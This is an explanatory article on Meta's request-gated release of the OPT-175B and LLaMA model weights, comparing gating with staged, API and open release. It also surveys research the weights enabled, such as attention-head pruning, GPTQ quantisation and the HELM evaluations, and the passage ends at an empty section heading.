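# Request-gated releases of large language model weights: OPT-175B and LLaMA

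## What are model weights, and why would a developer release them only on request?

In a gated release, a developer gives an AI model's files only to people who apply and are approved. Meta, the company behind Facebook, released two large language models this way, OPT-175B in May 2022 and LLaMA in February 2023. Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Within a week of LLaMA's release, anyone could download it from a public file-sharing network without asking Meta. Why a company would restrict access to such files, and why the restriction might fail, depends mostly on what the files contain.

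### What the file contains

A language model is a long chain of multiplications and additions. It takes the user's text as numbers and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the chain again. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that the chain multiplies by. They start out random. Training runs the model over a large amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability. Meta trained OPT-175B on roughly 180 billion tokens using 992 GPUs (specialised processors), according to its technical report, *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022).

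When training ends, the weights stop changing and the developer saves them to a file. That file contains nearly everything the developer paid for. The code needed to run the model is short by comparison and often public, so anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model unmonitored and alter it.

This process produces a base model, which only continues text. When Zhang and colleagues gave OPT-175B a direct instruction, it tended to write an imaginary dialogue that opened with the instruction instead of carrying it out. Getting a model to follow instructions, or to refuse some of them, takes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Meta's team did no fine-tuning for OPT-175B. They also left out the known methods for reducing toxic output, because they aimed to replicate GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the same size. LLaMA was a base model too.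 Neither model had trained refusals to remove, so most of the protection against misuse had to come from controlling who held the file.

How big is the file? The rule is simple:

file size ≈ number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits (2 bytes), so OPT-175B's 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes (GB). Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which shrinks the file but somewhat reduces output quality. At 4 bits per weight, the file is a quarter of the size. Actual file sizes differ slightly because the weight counts in model names are rounded.

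| Model | Weights | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | 350 GB | 87.5 GB |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 130 GB | 32.5 GB |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |

These numbers matter for gating because a model has to fit in a computer's memory to run at a useful speed. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), the company's code could run the model on 16 NVIDIA V100 GPUs, which works out at about 22 GB of weights on each. Few people have that hardware at home, so most of the public couldn't have run OPT-175B whatever Meta decided about applications. LLaMA-7B at 4 bits, by contrast, would fit in the memory of an ordinary laptop. Azhar, Touvron and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13B version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could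 run on a single GPU. By 2023, then, the application process had to restrict much of the access that file size had restricted a year earlier.

### The other ways to release a model

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, but withheld the full version. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), cited concerns about misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI released a version with 124 million weights immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. In this approach, called staged release, everyone eventually gets the model, but the weaker versions come first so that the developer can look for harm before releasing a stronger one. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who worked on language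 had reacted largely negatively, and that one of their complaints was that OpenAI had no motive for withholding the model beyond media attention.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported minimal evidence of misuse after nine months in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. OpenAI later told a US government agency that this had given it the confidence to publish GPT-2's full weights. The finding is hard to interpret because the team had monitored public forums, where people discussed misuse but showed no sign of carrying it out at scale, and acknowledged that it could not see much of what governments or skilled criminal groups were doing. Perhaps the delay helped, or perhaps GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Students at Brown University had meanwhile published a similar model, which weakened the case for further delay.

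OpenAI also made a small gated release of GPT-2, which drew less attention. While the largest versions were still private, it worked with four institutions (Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin). It gave them the model under a signed agreement, a secure interface for generating text from it, or both. Under the standard terms, as summarised by Solaiman and colleagues, a partner could not pass the model to anyone else or use it commercially. It had to update OpenAI on its research every four weeks and submit any manuscript for safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. The agreement lapsed at the end of the evaluation period. These terms were much tighter than a form and a licence, and the team said they took extensive negotiation, which is feasible with four partners but would be very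 slow with hundreds.

In June 2020, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 through an API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program talks to another) instead of releasing its weights. The model stayed on OpenAI's servers, which received text from users and returned text. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, the models were too large for most outsiders to run, and the company could respond to misuse by cutting a customer off, which it couldn't do once the customer had the weights. OpenAI reviewed each proposed application before it went live and said it would terminate access for uses such as harassment and spam. Researchers could see what the model wrote but very little of how it produced that text, a complaint Zhang and colleagues made on the opening page of their report.

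EleutherAI, a loose collective of volunteer and professional researchers, instead let anyone download its 20-billion-weight model, GPT-NeoX-20B, for free from 9 February 2022 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits commercial use (EleutherAI, 2022). In the accompanying paper, *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) argued that many properties of language models appear only at large scale, so safety researchers need access to large models to study them. They added that keeping weights private is not enough to prevent misuse and mainly holds back researchers outside a few organisations. They seem right about the effect on researchers, but their point about misuse is weaker, because keeping weights private could still reduce misuse without preventing it entirely, and they offered the point as a belief with little evidence.

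Later in 2022, BigScience, a research community of over a thousand people, released BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion weights. Anyone could download it, and BigScience relied on a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which lists prohibited uses, to restrict what people did with it.

### Where a gate fits

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), by Irene Solaiman, who had also led the GPT-2 report, describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access (a website where people can try the model), API access, downloadable weights, and fully open, where the training data and every other component are also public. Gating is a separate choice, in which a developer who has decided how people will reach the model then decides whether to let in everyone or only selected people. OpenAI's early API and the OPT-175B download were both gated.

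A developer can revoke a user's access to an API at any time, but it can restrict access to downloadable weights only before the user downloads them. In a paper dated February 2023, the month of LLaMA's release, Solaiman called gating "unreliable as a technical mechanism" for downloadable models, because researchers share things within their own circles and the developer cannot monitor whether someone has passed the weights to an unauthorised friend. She had a recent example of weights getting out early. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, before their planned release. She still thought a gate worth having, since it puts some barrier in the way of sharing.

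Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, pointed out in *Structured Access* (2022) that a file of weights is both information that people can copy and inspect and a tool that does useful work. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane called this structured access, and GPT-3's API was his early example. It requires controls on who may use the model and for what, as well as controls on modification and copying, because a user who can retrain the model can remove the developer's limits.

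Handing over the file gives up most of those controls. The developer can't take the information back if the model turns out to be more harmful than expected, and can't be sure that recipients will keep it to themselves. The developer also can't release only the harmless part. Shevlane described DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. The release was useless to people without a substitute for that code, while those who found one could use the full model. Shevlane also considered giving local copies to a select group of users, as a gated release does, and judged this likely to be less secure than the equivalent control on a cloud service.

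An obvious objection to structured access is that it lets a handful of companies decide who may use the technology. Shevlane replied that open release doesn't distribute that power either, since it lets each user do as they like but gives nobody a say over what others do. He wanted governments or independent bodies to set the rules of access. This seems a fair answer in principle, but it depends on such bodies existing. Request-gated releases have the same problem on a smaller scale, since somebody must review the applications. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access during a staged release, partly so that outside auditors would not fear losing access after publishing unflattering findings.

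A gated download is a compromise between an API and an open file. Researchers get the actual weights, which they can inspect and alter in ways an API doesn't allow, while the developer keeps some control over who has them and, through the licence, how they are used. Zhang and colleagues explained why Meta chose this approach for OPT-175B. They hoped that limiting the model to researchers under a non-commercial licence would focus effort on measuring its flaws before businesses deployed it widely. Sharing the weights would also save other groups from training their own copies. They put the carbon dioxide emissions from training at 75 tons for OPT-175B, against an estimated 500 for GPT-3.

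Releasing weights only on request protects the developer less as the number of recipients grows, because any one of them can leak a copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each recipient independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the file. With four recipients, as for GPT-2, the chance of a leak is about 0.4%. With a thousand, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A release that serves research well has to include many people, which raises the risk of a leak.

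On 3 May 2022, Meta invited researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories to apply for the 350 GB OPT-175B model for non-commercial research. The smaller OPT models, up to 66 billion weights, needed no approval. LLaMA followed on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, and Meta AI promised in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) to grant the same groups access case by case, again for non-commercial research. This time researchers had to apply for every size, including the 14 GB one.

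## Who could get OPT-175B, and what did they receive?

In the summer of 2022, researchers from the groups Meta had invited could request OPT-175B through an online form. According to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022), published on 26 July, the company gave high priority to applicants who linked to their previous publications, had an email address at an academic institution or industry research lab, and described in detail how they planned to use the model. Meta also checked every form by hand for consistency and accuracy. Applicants who passed received a link to download the weights, but at least one applicant with a university address heard nothing for more than a week.

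These checks could show that an applicant was a real researcher with a plausible project. The published criteria did not cover how the applicant would store the weights or who else in the laboratory could copy them, although the risk of a leak would depend on both.

Meta wanted outsiders to study the model's faults. It argued in its announcement that when only a few rich laboratories can examine large models, only they can design ways to detect and reduce the harm. Zhang and colleagues added that the whole research community should decide what counts as bias, toxicity or harm, and that it needs access to models to do so. Meta described the form as a way to expand access gradually, and said it would take researchers' feedback into account before considering any use beyond research.

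### The July figures

By 26 July, twelve weeks after the announcement, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for the model. Meta had granted access to 668 "entities" in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry research labs. It didn't describe the other 290 or so.

The ratio of 668 to 4,500, about 15%, isn't an acceptance rate. The 4,500 includes individuals as well as institutions, while the 668 appears to count organisations, so ten successful applicants from one university might add ten to the first figure and one to the second. Meta was also still working through the requests, so many of the people without access may have been waiting for an answer. It didn't report how many it had refused.

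Each approved entity presumably sent at least one request, so Meta had approved at least about 15% of requests by late July. The true share could be much higher. If each of the 300 universities had five successful applicants (an invented number) and every other entity had one, Meta would have approved 1,868 requests, or about 42%.

The number of recipients matters more for security than the acceptance rate. If each recipient had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the invented figure used earlier, the chance of at least one leak among 668 recipients would be 49%.

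The requests included proposals for work on protein design, translation for languages with little available text, proofs in mathematical logic, moderation of online platforms and analysis of bias in survey interviews. Meta's list doesn't show how many of these proposals led to finished research.

### What came with the weights

Meta required approval only for the OPT-175B weights. It released the code, a log of the training run and a set of smaller models to everyone.

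Meta had used the code, called metaseq, to train the model, and recipients could also use it to run the model. Researchers could consult the code for details the technical report had left out. Zhang and colleagues believed metaseq was the only public code for training a GPT-style model of this size on NVIDIA GPUs without pipeline parallelism, a technique that places successive layers of a model on different processors.

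The logbook, which was more unusual, contained 114 pages of notes by the engineers who kept the training going on 992 GPUs. Hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and take more than 100 machines out of service in about two months. Zhang and colleagues estimated that there were also more than 70 automatic restarts.

Some of the trouble came from the training process itself. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, sometimes shot up instead of falling. The team usually went back to an earlier saved copy of the weights and continued with a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights smaller. At one point the engineers tried a simpler training algorithm, saw progress stall and switched back. Developers seldom publish ad hoc changes like these, probably because testing the effect of each one separately would take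 a lot of extra computing. The logbook gave teams planning their own large models a realistic idea of the staff and spare hardware they would need.

The 75 tons of carbon emissions that Meta reported for OPT-175B covered only the training of the final model. The team estimated that including the smaller models, experiments and downtime would roughly double that figure.

The smaller models went down to 125 million weights. Meta had trained them on the same data with similar settings, so researchers could study how a model's behaviour changes with size. The 30-billion version was the largest available on the day of the announcement, and the 66-billion one followed later. All the smaller models came under the same licence as OPT-175B. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had labelled the 30-billion version with the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. It corrected its labels after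 a user pointed this out in a forum thread, *Facebook/opt-30b license*.

Meta required approval for the model with 175 billion weights but not for the one with 66 billion, and the technical report's section on release gives no reason for this cutoff. The smaller model was trained on the same text and could presumably produce many of the same insults and stereotypes. The cutoff makes more sense if Meta was mainly worried about the one model that matched GPT-3 in size, which would attract the most attention and business interest.

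### What the licence allowed

Under Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022), recipients could copy, modify and distribute the software only for non-commercial research. Meta ruled out:

- commercial use, and use in production (running the model as part of a working service);
- military purposes and work in the service of nuclear technology;
- surveillance, including any research or development related to it;
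- biometric processing, such as identifying people by their faces or fingerprints;
- any use that infringed other people's rights or broke the law, including access from countries under a US embargo.

These limits also applied to the model's output, so a company couldn't get around them by having a university generate text for its product. Recipients had to cover Meta's losses and legal fees if someone made a claim against Meta over their use of the model. Any breach ended the licence automatically, and Meta could also end it at any time by sending a notice.

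The licence for OPT-175B allowed more sharing than the application process might suggest. Each recipient got a personal, non-transferable licence, but could distribute the software for non-commercial research if they included a copy of the licence and credited Meta. Read literally, this would let an approved researcher send the files to a colleague who had never applied. OpenAI's standard agreement for GPT-2, by contrast, had barred partners from passing the model on. Meta used the same licence for the whole OPT family, and the permission makes obvious sense for the smaller models, which anyone could download. Unless Meta attached further terms to the OPT-175B download, the licence did little to stop recipients from sharing the model with people Meta had not approved.

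### What Meta disclosed about the model's behaviour

Zhang and colleagues compared OPT-175B with GPT-3 on 16 standard language tasks, such as answering school science questions and choosing the sensible ending to a story. OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and did worse on three. On the other three, both models' performance varied unpredictably with size, probably because the tests contained few questions. When the prompt included worked examples, OPT-175B's average fell somewhat behind GPT-3's. The team suspected that its testing set-up differed from OpenAI's.

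The tests related to harm gave a more mixed picture:

| Test | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech, no examples (F1) | .628 | .667 | Higher |
| Detecting hate speech, one example (F1) | .616 | .713 | Higher |
| Detecting hate speech, several examples, yes/no (F1) | .354 | .759 | Higher |
| Detecting hate speech, several examples, yes/no/neither (F1) | .672 | .812 | Higher |
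| CrowS-Pairs, preference for stereotypes | 67.2 | 69.5 | Lower |
| StereoSet, combined score | 60.8 | 60.0 | Higher |

In the hate-speech test, the model read a statement and answered whether it was racist or sexist. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged statements that really were hateful) with recall (the share of hateful statements that the model flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

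A perfect score is 1. OPT-175B won in every version of the test, but the gap was widest in the version where GPT-3's score fell to .354. Zhang and colleagues suggested that OPT-175B might have been better at recognising abuse because it had trained on a lot of unmoderated social media discussion, or that OpenAI might have added safety controls to its API that changed GPT-3's answers. The team could reach GPT-3 only through that API, so it couldn't tell which explanation was right. Similarly, it couldn't reproduce OpenAI's published GPT-3 results on a reading test. An outsider checking OPT-175B's scores would have the weights and so wouldn't face this problem.

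CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in a pair, so a model with no preference would score 50. OPT-175B scored worse than GPT-3 on seven of the nine categories, including gender, race and age. It tied with GPT-3 on disability and did better on religion. The two models scored almost the same on StereoSet, which also measures whether a model prefers sensible sentences to meaningless ones. These results suggest that OPT-175B was at most slightly more biased than GPT-3.

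To measure toxicity, the team generated 25 short continuations of each of 10,000 prompts and estimated how likely each continuation was to be toxic. OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or PaLM, a Google model. The output of all three became more toxic as the prompts did. Zhang and colleagues again suspected that social media data contributed to OPT-175B's toxicity. They wrote that the model was highly prone to toxic language even when the prompt was fairly innocuous, and that prompts designed to provoke it were "trivial to find".

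*OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models* concluded that the technology wasn't ready for commercial use, which helps explain the non-commercial licence. That conclusion explains the screening of academics less well, since a published researcher can bring out the model's faults as easily as anyone else. The screening makes more sense as a way of giving the model to people likely to study those faults and write about them.

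### Two other models released on request

On 5 August 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot built from OPT-175B that could search the internet and remember earlier conversations. As with OPT, Meta gave everyone the smaller versions, with 3 billion and 30 billion weights, but asked people to apply for the 175-billion version. Only the groups eligible for OPT-175B could get access, according to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Approved applicants received download instructions, according to ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3*, the project page on Meta's platform for dialogue research. Running the 175-billion version required 384 GB of GPU memory, compared with 56 GB for the 30-billion version.

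Meta also let any adult in the United States talk to the chatbot on a public website. Visitors had to acknowledge that it might write untrue or offensive things and agree not to provoke it deliberately. It still produced offensive replies within days. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, called them painful to see but defended public demonstrations as necessary for improving such systems. Users flagged roughly 290 (0.11%) of the 260,000 messages covered by user feedback as inappropriate. That rate probably understates the problem, because only a quarter of participants gave feedback.

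Meta combined a public website with a request form, so ordinary people could find faults in the chatbot without being able to alter it. In its announcement of OPT-175B, Meta included no such website and offered people without approval only the smaller models.

The same year, researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-130B, an English and Chinese model with 130 billion weights. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) described the weights as "publicly accessible", but in a copy of the project's front page kept by the public software index Ecosyste.ms, the "Download Model" link leads to a Google form. Once they had access, users downloaded 60 pieces and joined them into a 260 GB file. The front page lists no eligible groups or priority criteria, so applicants had less idea than Meta's applicants of what would count in their favour.

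The developers published the GLM-130B code under Apache 2.0 but put the weights under separate terms. Like Meta's license, *The GLM-130B License* allows only non-commercial research and excludes military use. It does not specifically ban surveillance or biometric work, but it forbids users from doing anything that might undermine China's national security and national unity or harm the public interest. Disputes go to a court in Beijing, whereas Meta chose the courts of San Mateo County, California. A foreign university that wanted to compare OPT-175B with GLM-130B therefore had to accept two sets of political and legal conditions.

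The hardware requirements differed too. Zeng and colleagues stored GLM-130B's weights in 4 bits each with almost no loss of quality, so the model could run on four RTX 3090s, graphics cards sold to gamers. They attributed the small loss to a property of their own model, so the same method might not have worked as well on OPT-175B. Still, by 24 August 2022, less than four months after Meta's announcement, a determined hobbyist could have assembled a machine able to run a model of over 100 billion weights.

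### Whom the criteria left out

The newsletter article *GPT-Free* called OPT "open source" and described access to it as nearly unfettered. Open-source software is usually defined as available to anyone for any purpose, and OPT-175B met neither condition. Some programmers resented Meta's use of the word "open" for a model that businesses couldn't use. They were right that the model wasn't open, but a company may still have good reasons to release one like it.

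In Slator's article *Meta open sources its latest large language model*, Pineau acknowledged "a non-zero risk" that releasing OPT-175B would cause harm or damage the company's reputation. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, warned in the same article that harmful content could also come from applications that researchers built on top of the model. A ban on commercial use addresses part of this concern by keeping the model out of products made by people who obey the licence.

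The Next Web (2022) pointed out that Meta also stood to gain, since outside experts would find flaws and fixes for free and sharing the model might soften criticism of the company's secrecy. This is a fair point about Meta's motive, but it doesn't show whether the restrictions were sensible, because a fully open release would also have given Meta free testers, probably more.

A better objection is that the priority criteria worked against Meta's own aim of bringing in more voices. A first-year doctoral student has no publications to link to, and an independent researcher has no institutional email address. People in government and civil society were officially eligible, but they couldn't meet all three criteria because their addresses didn't match an academic institution or an industry lab. A civil rights group, for example, might have good reason to test how a model writes about the people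 the group represents. About 290 approved entities were neither universities nor industry labs, which suggests that some such groups received access, though Meta's figures don't identify them.

The licence also barred researchers in embargoed countries from using even the smallest model. Meta prohibited all research relating to surveillance, so someone who wanted to show how a police force might misuse the model, even to help prevent that misuse, would have had reason to hesitate.

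These exclusions probably mattered less than they appear to, at least in 2022. *GPT-Free* reported that Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit, wanted to use OPT-175B but noted that "few research labs actually have the infrastructure to run this model". Many of the people Meta turned away, or never heard from, couldn't have run the model either. They could still download the 66-billion-parameter version, or EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B.

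The people who lost most were those who could rent enough computing power but lacked the right affiliation. Approval would have let them study how a model of GPT-3's size behaves, which they couldn't learn from the smaller models. Meta could have helped them by accepting a reference from an established researcher in place of an institutional address, though this would have meant more work for whoever read the forms.

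## What could researchers do with the weights that an API did not allow?

Through OpenAI's API, a researcher studying GPT-3 in 2022 could see the model's replies and the probabilities it assigned to some tokens. A researcher with a model's weights could also see every intermediate calculation, change any of the numbers and run the model again. Most of the studies below date from 2022 and early 2023, when few models of GPT-3's size existed outside large companies. Stronger open-weight models have since replaced OPT, though some of the methods are still in use.

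### Looking inside and switching parts off

As text passes through a language model, each layer turns one set of numbers into another. Anyone with the weights can record these intermediate numbers, called activations, and compute gradients, which measure how much the model's error would change if a number inside the model changed slightly.

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) investigated how much of OPT-66B takes part in in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. The model has 64 layers. Each contains 72 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The 4,608 heads hold 21.7 billion weights and the 64 feed-forward networks hold 43.4 billion.

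The obvious way to find out whether a component matters is to switch it off and see how far the model's accuracy falls. The team did this for the feed-forward networks. The heads were too numerous, because the team was testing 14 tasks with zero, one and five examples each, which makes 42 tests per head and more than 190,000 in all. It estimated their importance from gradients instead:

importance of a head = average of | head's output × gradient of the error with respect to that output |

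The product approximates how much the error would change if the head's output were set to zero. One forward and one backward pass over a task's data give the scores of all heads at once.

The researchers then removed heads, starting with the least important, and retested the model after every 10%. Average accuracy barely changed until they had removed about 70% of the heads. The model could lose fewer of its feed-forward networks, about 20% when the prompt contained no examples and only 10% when it contained some. Removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the networks together lowered average accuracy by about five percentage points when the prompt contained no examples.

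Largely the same attention heads mattered across tasks. Some of them were good at finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. Bansal and colleagues suggested that OPT-66B might be undertrained for in-context learning, because so much of the model contributed so little.

Researchers could not run this experiment through an API, because an API doesn't give users access to individual attention heads. The team chose OPT-66B because it was the largest openly accessible model in the OPT family, so the work did not require Meta's approval.

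### Compressing the model

Quantisation was a more practical use of the weights. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, and the simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest one. This works well at 8 bits, but at 3 or 4 bits the rounding errors can add up and ruin the model.

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, reduced the damage by letting the weights that are still unrounded make up for the errors in those already rounded. The method works as follows:

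1. Run 128 random passages of web text, each 2,048 tokens long, through the model and record the inputs that reach each layer.
2. In the first layer, round the first weight in each row of the weight matrix to the nearest allowed value.
3. Adjust the other weights in the row so that the layer's output on the recorded inputs stays as close as possible to the original.
4. Round the next weight, as adjusted, and repeat to the end of the row.
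5. Go on to the later layers, using inputs that have already passed through the compressed ones.

Suppose a row has two weights, both 1.4, the two inputs are always equal, and the weights must be rounded to whole numbers. The original output is 2.8 times the input. Rounding each weight separately gives 1 + 1 = 2, an error of 0.8. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 1 and raises the second from 1.4 to 1.8 to compensate. The second then rounds to 2, so the total is 3 and the error is 0.2.

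Real inputs are only partly correlated, so the method has to work out how far to move each remaining weight:

change in the remaining weights = − (w − rounded w) ÷ [H⁻¹]qq × (column q of H⁻¹)

Here w is the weight just rounded, q is its position in the row, and the matrix H = 2XXᵀ is calculated from the recorded inputs X. The entries of H⁻¹ reflect how well one input can substitute for another.

An earlier method used the same formula but chose the rounding order separately for each row, always taking the weight that would cause the least error, so each row needed its own sequence of updates to H⁻¹. Frantar and colleagues found that the order made little difference in large layers, so they used one order for every row and shared the updates. For a square matrix as wide as OPT-175B's layers (12,288), this cuts the work by a factor of roughly 12,000. Rounding the whole model took 4.2 hours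 on a single A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory.

The table gives each model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits, simple rounding | 4 bits, GPTQ | 3 bits, simple rounding | 3 bits, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 8.34 | 10.54 | 8.37 | 7,300 | 8.68 |
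| BLOOM-176B | 8.11 | 8.37 | 8.21 | 571 | 8.64 |

At 4 bits, simple rounding gave OPT-175B worse perplexity than the uncompressed 13-billion-parameter version, while GPTQ left its perplexity almost unchanged. Perplexity is a poor measure of bias or toxicity, though, and Frantar and colleagues wrote that the effect of compression on bias still needed thorough study.

Their work also showed that OPT-66B, the model Bansal and colleagues had examined, compressed unusually badly and that many units in its early layers were dead, meaning that they contributed nothing. Bansal and colleagues had found that with zero or one example in the prompt, removing any single feed-forward network from the first 30 layers usually did no harm. Dead units may be part of the reason. If so, other models might have far fewer networks that can be removed without harm.

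Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, went further and deleted weights, using the same kind of compensation. They set half of OPT-175B's weights to zero in about four hours on one A100. Perplexity improved slightly, from 8.35 to 8.21, which they thought was specific to the dataset. Deleting the half closest to zero, the standard method that needs little compute, raised perplexity to about 43,000. Average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks was 70.3% before SparseGPT pruning and 70.5% after.

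Deleting weights harmed large models less than small ones. Removing half the weights raised the perplexity of the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model from 14.62 to 17.46 (lower is better), while the 66-billion-parameter model stayed at about 9.3. Deleting half the weights and storing the rest in 4 bits took the same memory as storing all of them in 3 bits, and gave better results (8.29 against 8.68).

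OPT-175B itself is now mainly of historical interest, but the developers of a newer quantisation method still compared it with GPTQ in *G²PTQ* (2026).

### Getting around the hardware barrier

An approved applicant who couldn't run OPT-175B had gained very little. These were the options by March 2023:

| Method | GPUs needed for OPT-175B | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | Five A100s (80 GB each) | Baseline |
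| 8 bits, an earlier method | Three A100s | About the same |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | One A100 | About 3.25 times faster |
| 4 bits, FlexGen | One T4 (16 GB), plus 208 GB of ordinary memory | About one token per second across 144 prompts |

GPTQ had to compress OPT-175B to 3 bits per weight to fit it on one A100 GPU. The compressed weights took about 63 GB, and cached data for earlier tokens took up to 9 GB more. On the cheaper A6000, compression cut the number of GPUs needed from eight to two and the time per token from 589 to 130 milliseconds.

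The last method in the table needed only a 16 GB GPU of a kind that cloud companies rent out. *FlexGen* (Sheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) kept most of the model in ordinary memory or on disk and copied it to the GPU a layer at a time. Copying is slow, so the program runs many prompts through each layer before fetching the next. Its best result for OPT-175B used 144 prompts at once and took about 4,000 seconds to write 32 tokens for each, or about one token per second overall. A wait of over an hour would be impractical for chat but might be acceptable for a benchmark run overnight. The two existing systems that could spread a model over memory and disk in this way wrote about 0.01 tokens per second.

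Sheng and colleagues ran their speed tests on dummy weights instead of Meta's, since the time it takes to multiply numbers doesn't depend on their values. They needed the real weights only to check that 4-bit storage hadn't harmed the model. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 75.8% to 75.6%.

Awkwardly for gated releases, this research helped lower the cost of running OPT-175B, which had kept most people out at first. By March 2023 that cost had fallen a great deal. Frantar and colleagues acknowledged that GPTQ made very large models more accessible "for better or for worse".

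Better small models soon lowered the hardware barrier more than compression had. Zhang and colleagues had already cited research suggesting that many large language models had been trained on too little text for their size. LLaMA-13B at 16 bits per weight needed less than half the memory of OPT-175B at 3 bits. After LLaMA's release in February 2023, a university group with one good GPU had little reason to fit a 175-billion-weight model onto it. Quantisation became the way to run the new, smaller models on laptops.

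### Fine-tuning

Researchers who have the weights can also fine-tune a model, or train it further, which is the usual way to correct its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues tested how often OPT-175B gave unsafe replies in conversation and compared it with two chatbots that developers had fine-tuned on carefully chosen dialogues. On the prompts in the "unsafe" category, OPT-175B scored .567, and the chatbots scored .250 and .289 (lower is better). The chatbots were also much smaller and had different training data, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole gap, but Zhang and colleagues concluded that anyone using OPT-175B for dialogue should fine-tune it first. Meta did so when it built BlenderBot 3.

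Fine-tuning is the use of weights that is easiest to offer through an API. As Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) noted in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 on its servers. Customers upload examples and can use the resulting model, but never receive its weights. Because OpenAI chooses the training method and can reject examples, this is a poor substitute for having the weights when researchers want to test an unusual method or study the effects of harmful training data.

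Fine-tuning a model usually takes more memory than running it, so few outside groups could have fine-tuned OPT-175B. The derivative models that became famous, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, were fine-tuned from LLaMA, which was smaller.

### Testing the model and repeating the test

Some of the most useful research on OPT-175B tested only its outputs. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions. They measured accuracy, bias, toxicity and robustness to small changes in the text across 16 main uses, such as answering questions and summarising news. The average model previously had results for 18% of these uses, and HELM raised the figure to 96%.

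OPT-175B's results included some that Meta hadn't reported:

- It was the best of the 30 models at predicting English-language tweets, but it did about 40% worse on African American English than on White English (2.114 against 1.506 bits per byte, where lower is better). Every model showed a gap of this kind.
- It was close to chance (50.1%) at judging whether online comments were toxic. Zhang and colleagues had found it better than GPT-3 at detecting hate speech.
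- On a test of choosing the likeliest next event, it scored 79.1% when the researchers presented each answer in a separate prompt and 30.2% when they listed the answers together, as in an exam.

The second finding doesn't strictly contradict Meta's, because the datasets, prompts and measures differed. The third suggests how much such differences can matter, which makes it more plausible that Meta's testing set-up explained some of the gaps between its results and OpenAI's.

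In HELM, Liang and colleagues treated every model as a black box that takes in a prompt and returns text and probabilities, so that they could compare models available only through an API with models whose weights they could run. They could therefore have tested OPT-175B just as well through an API, if Meta had offered one. Testing the models with available weights was not obviously cheaper. It took about 19,500 GPU-hours, which would cost $39,000 at a hypothetical price of $2 an hour, while the commercial APIs cost $38,001.

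The weights matter more when researchers want to repeat a test later. A company can alter or withdraw the model behind its API, but researchers who have the weights can keep running the same model. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3 in 2022, they wondered whether OpenAI had added safety controls since 2020. The most accurate model overall in HELM was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which OpenAI later withdrew from its API, so outsiders can no longer run new tests on it. They can still check the old scores because Liang and colleagues published every prompt and reply.

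Only people with access to a gated model's weights can repeat experiments that use them. A reviewer who wanted to check GPTQ's figures for OPT-175B needed Meta's approval or a colleague who had it, but could check the figures for BLOOM just by downloading the model.

### Which studies needed the gated model?

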